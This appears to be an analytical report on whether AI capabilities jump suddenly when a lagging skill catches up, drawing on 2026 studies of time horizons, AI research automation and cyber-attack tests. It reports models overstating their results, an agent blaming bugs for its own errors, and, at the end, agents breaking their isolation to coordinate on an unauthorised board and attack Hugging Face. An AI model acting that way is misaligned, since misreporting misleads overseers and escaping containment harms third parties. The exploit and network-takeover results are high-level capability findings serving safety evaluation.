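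Three automatic classifiers judged shape, size and colour. Progress looks smooth when their scores are averaged, because good scores for shape and size offset a poor one for colour. If the scores are multiplied instead, the result stays low until colour improves and then rises sharply. Okawa and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to combine skills depends on the product of its abilities at each skill, and that this explains some of the sudden gains in large models.

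The experiment shows a lagging skill holding back skills that are already good, but it is weaker evidence for multiplication than it first appears, because the researchers defined the score as a product. That definition is sensible, since a small red triangle is not what they asked for. However, when shape and size are almost perfect, the product nearly equals the colour score, so the whole rises only as sharply as colour does, as in the first column of the table above. The sudden jump therefore came mainly from the late rise of the lagging skill.

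Their mathematical model describes a different situation, in which a system must learn many skills and any of them may come last. If the system has a chance p of learning each missing skill in any period, the probability that it has learned all n skills after t periods is (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, it is more likely than not to have learned a given skill after 7 periods, all of ten skills after 26 and all of a hundred after 48. A task that needs a hundred skills therefore takes less than twice as long to master as one that needs ten, so once the system can do moderately complicated tasks, much more complicated ones follow quickly. The model assumes that the system learns the skills independently and never forgets them.

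The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of celebrities' faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour. The results only partly matched the earlier ones, because the model learned one new combination before some of the combinations it had trained on. They warn against applying their findings directly to large commercial models.

### Long tasks and errors that breed errors

Some skills are needed at every step of a task, so the chance of failure compounds across all the steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured one such skill, carrying out a plan without mistakes. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or to know anything beyond the list.

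If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it has probability s of completing a task of ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a success rate of one half, that is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Gains that look trivial on a short test therefore multiply the length of the tasks a model can finish.

Almost all the models did the first step nearly perfectly, but even the best model in the first experiment, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than small ones, although their accuracy on the first step was the same.

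The models also became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns, replacing some of the right answers with wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. This happened with very large models too, but the accuracy of models trained to reason before answering stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

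The researchers then asked leading models of 2025 to add many numbers in one go, and measured the longest list each could add correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 was 99.99 percent accurate per step and Gemini 99.81 percent. On a task of 1,000 steps, GPT-5 would then succeed about 90 percent of the time and Gemini about 16 percent. If those models had been successive versions from one company, a user with such a task would have seen the success rate jump, while scores on a short test would have barely changed.

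Adding numbers from a list is very different from real work, where a model can choose among several correct routes and undo a mistake. But errors still tend to follow earlier errors in realistic tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when an AI agent strayed from the usual course of a task, it became 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray at its next action. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long tasks to 44 percent in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from their first error.

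The ability to notice mistakes is especially important because a system uses it at every step. Suppose a system makes an error on one in ten steps of a 100-step task. If it catches and repairs half of its errors, it completes the task correctly 0.6 percent of the time. If it catches and repairs 90 percent of them, it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and if it catches and repairs 99 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Weakness in checking its own work could therefore hold back a system that is strong in every other way, until a fairly short period of improvement removes that limit.

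Real failure rates may not follow this arithmetic exactly. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time fitted the early data well. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a comparison between different tasks can't show this. Suppose an agent fails at 1 percent of the steps in easy tasks and 10 percent in hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The average risk starts at 5.5 percent but falls to about 2 percent after 20 steps, only because most of the hard attempts have already ended. Researchers have to run the same task many times to learn how the risk changes within it. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It considers the likely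 alternative to be runs that either go well or go completely wrong, for reasons nobody can yet predict, rather than a gentler decline.

### Taking a skill away and putting it back

The most direct test of the lagging-skill argument would be to hold one skill back while the others improve, then restore it. Few experiments come close to this. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to apply sequences of simple operations, drawn from a set of 24, to strings of letters. The model first imitated worked examples, then practised by trial and error, with a reward for each correct final answer. In one experiment, they removed eight of the operations from the practice stage and later restored them in different ways.

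Without the eight operations, the model did worse on problems that required them. Practising the operations one at a time did not restore its performance on the longer combinations, but practising them in combinations largely did. In a related test on unseen combinations of four operations, the model scored 4.8 percent before practice, 14.8 percent after practising single operations and 42.6 percent after practising combinations of three.

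The simple argument assumes that a feat becomes possible as soon as the last skill is good enough. Here, combining that skill with the others took separate practice. Such practice would give observers some time after the skill appears and before the feat does. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a similar delay on number puzzles, between a model's first success with a new kind of solution and its reliable use of it. But developers who already train their systems on whole projects may close this gap without noticing it.

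In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), the best robot-control model succeeded at about 80 percent of single skills, such as those needed to handle one object, but at only about 16 percent of new tasks that combined them. If errors were independent, each task would have to use about eight skills for success to fall that far. The researchers attribute most of the model's remaining failures to combining the skills, not to the skills themselves.

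*Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) does the opposite and removes aids from a working system. An AI agent carried out 241 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science. It had three aids, each for a particular weakness: cards with useful knowledge, checks on its actions, and a memory of what it had already observed. Its average score was 85.2 with all three aids, between 65.0 and 70.9 with any two, between 46.5 and 57.4 with any one, and 37.7 with none.

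If each aid were a gate, removing any one would have brought the score close to zero. With all three removed, the score would be about 45 if their effects multiplied and about 36 if they added, and the actual result is closer to the additive prediction. Restoring the last missing aid added 14 to 20 points, and restoring the first added 9 to 20. On average the last aid added only slightly more than the first, so there was no jump. However, ScienceWorld gives points for partial progress, which favours a gradual result, and the agent had some ability in all three areas even without the aids.

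Borrowing a skill from another system can also reveal an overhang. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied visual puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few examples. They had a strong model describe each picture separately, so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule, and then passed the descriptions to a weaker model. The weaker model did far better than it had alone and came close to the strong one. The researchers also read through failed attempts and traced about 80 percent to misreading the pictures. The weaker model could already reason well enough to solve many of these puzzles before it could read the pictures accurately itself.

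In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which skills the task required, usually because they had designed it. They could decide which skills to withhold, measure each one, and tell whether a model lacked a skill or failed to combine the skills it had. With a real attack or an automated research project, evaluators have to guess which skills are needed. *STaD* (2026) shows one way to improve the guess, which is to help a model with one step after another until it solves the problem. On the hardest mathematics questions, the most common obstacle was translating the words into mathematics. On some easier tests, no single skill stood out, and a model could succeed at a skill in isolation but fail at it when a problem also required others.

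## Measurements of how fast the weakest skills catch up

The main reply to the argument is that lagging skills improve gradually. If so, their test scores should rise in steps, with long periods of partial success. Several groups have tracked separate skills for long enough to check this.

A weak skill can reach the level a feat requires without getting closer to the strong skills, because those keep improving too. Steady improvement in the weak skill gives people warning, but it shrinks the overhang only if the weak skill improves faster than the others.

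### Time horizons in different kinds of work

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first measured it on software and research tasks, where it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and possibly every four months since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to existing tests of other skills.

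In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models' horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model operates ordinary software by viewing the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind, which is consistent with these figures because a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months each.

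The tasks were short and simple. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, people succeeded about 73 percent of the time and typically needed 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI, while the best AI systems then scored a little over 40 percent. OSWorld's designers traced three quarters of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Toner gives an example from a public experiment in which AI agents tried to sell T-shirts online. Google's Gemini wrote a blog post that attributed its troubles to technical bugs, such as a "publish" button that didn't respond, but it had been clicking in the wrong place without detecting the error.

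When two skills double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose a model's horizon is 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, and both double every four months. Computer use reaches 100 minutes after 23 months, but by then the software horizon is 5,000 minutes, or about two working weeks. A task that needs a 100-minute horizon in both would become possible only when the model had far more software ability than the task required, even though computer use had improved smoothly. METR's comparison supports the reply's claim that lagging skills improve gradually, but it also supports the argument's claim that an overhang can last.

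Self-driving fell further behind, as the time horizon of Tesla's system doubled only about every 20 months. A skill whose horizon doubles every four months increases its lead over self-driving about fivefold each year. METR found no field in which progress had stalled, but computer use was the only one with very short horizons, so METR could not tell whether such skills tend to catch up or stagnate.

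METR's method also gives an estimate of how long AI models take to go from occasional to reliable success on tasks of a given length. METR models the probability that an AI with horizon h completes a task of length t as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t))), where a larger β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks β averaged roughly 0.6, so each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The success rate on tasks of a given length then takes 7.3 doublings to rise from 10 to 90 percent. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is almost two and a half years.

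The curve describes an average over many tasks of the same length, so a specific dangerous feat may not come with such a long warning. A model may always fail at a particular task and its successor may always complete it, while the average rises smoothly because different tasks change at different times. The same is true of Barak's S-shaped curves.

Software horizons have since reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the horizon at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is at that limit. If the computer-use horizon kept growing at its earlier pace from 2 minutes in March 2025, it would be a little over an hour by the end of 2026, but this is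 only an extrapolation. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

Even the software series depends on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were one to four hours long, the range the best models passed through in 2025. One extra success raises the score on those 14 tasks by 7 percentage points, so a small jump in the series could easily be chance, and a real one could go unnoticed.

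### Memory and forecasting

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) scored two OpenAI models, released almost two and a half years apart, on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence. Fourati's averages for GPT-5 use these scores.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023), percent | GPT-5 (2025), percent |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
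| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 50 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 27 | 58 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities. By GPT-5, three of them had risen to between 40 and 70 percent, but storing long-term memories was still at zero. Two snapshots can't show whether the three gains came in steps or all at once. The memory scores give no rate of progress to extrapolate, so they can't be used to predict when that ability will arrive. Observers would have the same problem if the skill were behind a gate.

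A score of zero can hide progress, as the strict scoring of GPT-3's arithmetic did. People also work around a weakness, for example by giving a model notes on its earlier work each time it starts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make a model look more general than it is. The workarounds also matter for the argument about sudden danger, because if notes do part of the job of memory, the other skills can already take effect, and adding real memory later makes less difference.

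Forecasting has been one of the quickest skills to catch up. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question between May and August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

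The gap was large in spring 2025 and almost gone twelve months later. These figures don't show whether it closed evenly or mostly with one new generation of models. Anyone who used the 2025 result to plan for several more years of human superiority would have been wrong.

The Metaculus result is some evidence against the idea that judgment is especially hard for AI, since forecasting is often described as a matter of judgment. But every forecasting question eventually gets a definite answer, which lets developers see what works. The result is therefore compatible with Toner's expectation that skills without such feedback will lag for longer.

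### How much of AI research AI can do

AI research is the combination of skills that matters most for further progress, because a system good at it could help remove its own remaining weaknesses. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes research as a process in which a failure at any of many steps can hold up the rest. Researchers design an improvement, develop ways to test it, build the infrastructure, catch bugs during training and add the successful ideas to a main training run. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

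The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

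METR's formula gives a rough way to judge whether this was a jump. With β at 0.6, the gain on the shorter tasks equals 1.7 doublings of the time horizon, and the gain on the longer tasks equals 2.1. Over seven months, that is one doubling every three to four months, close to the recent trend on METR's own software tasks. Steady progress at that rate is therefore enough to explain why success rates doubled or nearly tripled.

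OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in the agents' ability. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, the success rate rises even if the agents haven't improved. If researchers respond to better agents by delegating harder tasks of the same length, the success rate understates the improvement.

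The agents' success rates also vary widely within AI research. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the two outcomes were independent, agents would complete it alone about 20 percent of the time. If a person reliably wrote the serving code, that rate would rise to 79 percent. OpenAI gives these two rates for a single period, so they don't show whether the gap is closing.

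People still do much of this steering. Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

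Anthropic's numbers rose much more abruptly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development AI leads. That share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic counts a task as led by AI if Claude completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

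Such a definition can make a gradual change look steep. If Claude's share of the work on a typical task grew from 40 to 60 percent, many tasks would go from not counting to counting in full. Anthropic also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so errors in Claude's judgment could affect the measure.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tests at 1.9 times their historical rate (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But this was not a controlled experiment, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

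If the estimate is right, AI was speeding up AI research well before it could do all of the work. This fits the reply, because people were supplying the skills AI lacked while its strong skills took effect. But the early speed-up is not reassuring in itself. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

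### Research judgment as the lagging skill

Researchers at AI companies often say the agents lack judgment, or "taste". Anthropic's description of it includes picking worthwhile problems, knowing how much to trust a result and recognising when to abandon an approach. OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints in interviews, and very little of what agents produce there is high-level planning.

However, the lowest success rate that OpenAI reported is for serving code, which is a kind of programming. This doesn't show that agents are better at judgment, because researchers mostly do the planning themselves, and OpenAI can't measure how often agents succeed at work they aren't given.

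Anthropic has tried to measure judgment separately. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions from early 2026 when a person had chosen the wrong next step. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model's step or the person's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent.

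Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had done badly, so a score of 51 percent on this test doesn't mean that the model's judgment equalled a researcher's. With 129 cases, each percentage also has a margin of error of about eight points. The test is more useful for comparing models, and judgment seems to be improving moderately from one model to the next, without an obvious jump.

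Other research skills improved much faster over a similar period. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The two scales aren't comparable, but we would expect this pattern if an overhang were growing.

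In Anthropic's figures, Claude's success rate on open-ended engineering problems rose even more steeply, from 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. By METR's formula, this equals 3.7 doublings of the time horizon, more than twice the pace of the software trend. A Claude model again judged success, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can move the figures, so the increase may partly reflect what engineers were asking for. It still suggests that the ability to work without clear instructions can improve very quickly.

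Anthropic gave AI agents a whole research project, which was to work out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 in a week. The agents reached 97, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

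Epoch AI reported the other test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

Agents had a score to improve in both projects, so having one doesn't explain the difference. The problems may have differed in how much a persistent search could achieve without a new idea. Whatever the reason, 15 percent is a partial success, so the need to invent a method doesn't seem to block all progress.

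Epoch AI's test also shows why this skill is hard to track over time. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem, and they had already learned about the human method in training. It's impossible to tell how much of their improvement came from better invention rather than from having learned the answer. A discovery is a clean test only until models train on accounts of it, so evaluators have to keep finding new ones of similar difficulty.

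Less formal evidence points to a gradual shift. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's interviewees said that the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

Coey supports this view by arguing that people's scientific taste presumably comes from abilities that evolution favoured, and that AI has already matched people at others of that kind, such as recognising faces and guessing what someone is thinking. He doubts that science will be the last skill AI masters, and suggests that selling business software might take longer. Anthropic likewise thinks taste may be just another ability that AI fails at for a time and then becomes good at. But it also considers a future in which good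 judgment requires a new kind of model, in which case today's slow improvement might stop before it is enough for full automation.

AI research doesn't have to wait for AI to learn to set direction, as long as people can do it. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it takes 5 percent of a researcher's time and AI does everything else almost instantly, each researcher can direct twenty times as much work. That increase would be spread over the years in which AI learns the other 95 percent. Research could still accelerate greatly when AI takes over the last 5 percent, unless computing power is the limit by then.

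### Jaggedness profiles and the worst score

The studies above use different units, which makes it hard to say how far one skill lags behind another. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid this by measuring every skill in human standard deviations, as in their jaggedness index. They call the full list of a model's scores its jaggedness profile, which can cover mental abilities such as memory, practical skills such as programming, or the tasks people actually use a model for. They also suggest tracking the index from one model to the next.

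In their two-skill example, the index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics. The newer model was stronger and less uneven. The researchers think a large change in the index could be an early sign of danger. A more even set of skills may also mean that a system is gaining the all-round ability to carry out complex plans.

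The index can understate an overhang because Morris and colleagues cap extreme scores, for example at 3 standard deviations from the human average, so that a few extraordinary results don't dominate. If a model already scores 3 in mathematics, further improvement there leaves the index unchanged. Once its weakest skill also reaches 3, the index is zero, however far its other skills exceed human performance.

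A single weakness also affects the index less when the index covers more skills. If a model scores 2 on nine skills and −2 on a tenth, its index is 1.2. If it scores 2 on 99 skills and −2 on one more, its index is only 0.4. But if a dangerous feat requires the weak skill, the weakness limits the model equally in both cases. The full profile is therefore more useful than the index, if it includes the skills that the feat requires.

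The profile could also help predict how suddenly employers will replace workers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with very uneven skills is more likely to work alongside people, who cover its weaknesses. A system with more even skills may have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper or better than a person, then replace many workers quickly. In the lagging-skill argument, the sudden effect comes when the last weakness disappears, which is also when a system's skills become even enough for it to replace workers this way.

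One simple alternative is to judge a system by its worst score, which shows whether it can yet do something that needs every skill. But when skills are very uneven, Coey calls this measure a lagging indicator and "closer to the opposite of caution". For example, in the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, the worst score was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. By that measure, AI made no progress in almost two and a half years, while the average score more than doubled and the mathematics score rose from 40 to 100 percent.

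An evaluator who wants early warning of a sudden jump needs to score the weakest skill separately from the others. The weakest skill's score and rate of improvement help estimate when a task will become possible. The other scores show how capable the system could be at that point.

### Skills that the tests leave out

People tend to test skills for which tests are cheap to run and easy to mark. Developers can train models on such tasks, so models also improve fastest on them. METR adds that researchers may publish tests just when models are about to start making progress on them. Both habits make lagging skills seem to catch up more reliably than they do. The tests in METR's comparison mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, which METR says are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

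A test can also cover only a small part of the skill it is named for. On the visual puzzles in Google DeepMind's example, Gemini went from below the human average to above it in a single generation. On the everyday pictures that Guo and colleagues used in October 2026, the best model still answered barely half the questions correctly, far behind people. Someone who followed only the puzzles would have concluded that AI had caught up in vision. If a dangerous feat needed everyday vision, AI would still lack that skill.

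Once a weakness has a well-known test, developers try to improve that skill. This helps it catch up, but it makes the measured skills a poor guide to the unmeasured ones, which get no such effort. Developers may also raise the score more than the skill, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with practice on test-like tasks, so a gap that closes quickly on a test may remain in real work.

Tests also stop measuring progress once models score close to 100 percent or can complete METR's longest tasks. A weaker skill whose scores are still rising then appears to catch up, although the stronger skill may be improving just as fast beyond what the test can measure.

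Toner describes a colleague at Georgetown University who manages grant money. The job doesn't require exceptional intellect, but it involves several awkward computer systems, partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing whom to ask for an exception and how to stay on good terms with them. Little of this knowledge exists in a form that could be given to a model, and an AI built to do the job at Georgetown would probably need rebuilding for another university. None of the tests described here measures this skill, so they can't show whether AI systems are many years away from it or one release away.

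## Software attacks by AI in 2026: test results and incidents

Breaking into a computer system takes several skills, and in early 2026 AI was much better at finding software flaws than at the others. An attacker must find a flaw, turn it into a working means of access, called an exploit, and then get through further stages, often across many machines. A flaw by itself is seldom enough. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, explains in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) that attackers would have had to combine them with other flaws.

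### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In March, Anthropic reported that it had given Opus 4.6 the Firefox flaws and asked it to build a working attack from each. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Anthropic concluded that Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

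A month later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the Firefox experiment with the new model and got 181 working exploits, plus 29 attempts that gained partial control. They also ran both models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model could cause. The grades ranged from a simple crash, which mostly shows that the model has found a flaw, to complete control of the program, which shows that it can exploit one.

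*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) added two tests in which the model starts from a known flaw. ExploitBench divides the work of exploiting 41 browser flaws into 16 graded abilities. In ExploitGym, the model must produce a complete exploit for each of 898 flaws, with some of the usual defences switched off.

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
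|---|---|---|
| Simple crashes in open-source projects | about 260 | 595 |
| Complete control of an open-source program | 0 | 10 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Complete exploits in ExploitBench, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| Complete exploits in ExploitGym, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

The number of crashes slightly more than doubled, while complete exploits went from rare or absent to common. Mythos Preview is still better at finding flaws than at using them. For example, it found one in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

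Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute the change to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without help. A lagging skill can therefore catch up without anyone deliberately working on it, which makes it hard to predict when this will happen from what developers spend money on.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence up to June. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Seven months is much smaller than the century-long jumps in AI Impacts' survey, but it is a large step in a field where new models appear every few weeks.

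The review's conclusion about finding flaws is much less certain. At 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their software with Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

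In the CyberGym test, a model reads a description of a known flaw and only has to cause a crash. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports scores of 83 percent for Mythos Preview and 67 percent for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI uses a corrected score of 74 percent for Opus 4.6 and thinks scores are close to the test's ceiling, so the test may understate the difference between the two models.

Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. If so, progress in exploiting flaws, the lagging skill, also made the leading skill of finding them more useful.

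These results broadly fit the lagging-skill argument. Models could already find many flaws, and those flaws became far more dangerous once a model could exploit them. However, the ability to exploit flaws also rose well above its trend, so at least part of the jump came from a sudden gain in the lagging skill, in addition to any effect of that skill no longer holding back the others.

The reply also has support, because weaker versions came first. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice with Firefox, and it was the first Claude model to get much beyond triggering the flaw on ExploitBench. An early version of Mythos Preview, close to GPT-5.5 in ability, came between Opus 4.6 and the version Anthropic announced in April. Experts could also supply the missing skill by writing exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. Mythos Preview therefore changed less for a state's hackers than for beginners. Carlini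 and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to produce an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning.

The choice of measure also affects how sudden the change looks. Cheng and colleagues had models steal from simulated smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. The amount that Anthropic's models could take doubled every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next-best model, but this was roughly in line with the trend.

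Commentators drew the same distinction between the trend and its effects. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, calls the model an example of a "dangerous threshold effect". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend once he accounts for the model's size and the time since earlier models, but he agrees that the model crossed a threshold. He adds that the renewed ability to build larger models is close to a break in the trend.

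### Simulated attacks on a company network

Exploiting one program is only part of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, to test whether models can carry out a full attack. A model starts with access to the network and must get through 32 steps to take over all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

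The table below combines these results with results from two July publications, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 11 | none |
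| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

The average rises steadily, by about five to seven steps from each row to the next. Completions change more abruptly. There are none for months, then one model sometimes takes over the whole network, and soon afterwards later models usually do.

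The averages don't show how much individual attempts differed. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten attempts, 96 of them in the three complete attempts. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The three complete attempts therefore account for about four fifths of Mythos Preview's gain in average steps.

This suggests a hard stretch that a model either gets through or doesn't. According to TechInformed, the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. If every step had carried the same risk of failure, models averaging 16, 22 and 28.5 steps would have finished roughly 20, 45 and 80 percent of their attempts. In fact, Opus 4.6 finished none, Mythos Preview finished 30 percent, and the best result by July was 70 percent.

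Chance may also have made the change look sharper. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five on average still has about an 11 percent chance of failing ten in a row, so Opus 4.6's score of zero may understate how close it was to success. AISI also cannot always tell which skill is missing when a model stalls. The model may lack the security knowledge for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

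In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The same publication also reports the time horizon for shorter security tasks at an 80 percent success rate. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend, partly because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

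None of these simulations includes people or software defending the network, or penalizes a model for setting off an alarm. The results show that models can take over small, poorly defended networks, but not how well they would do against a well-defended company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data that did have defences. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and keep off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research,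 another AI safety organisation, and worked partly at OpenAI's offices.

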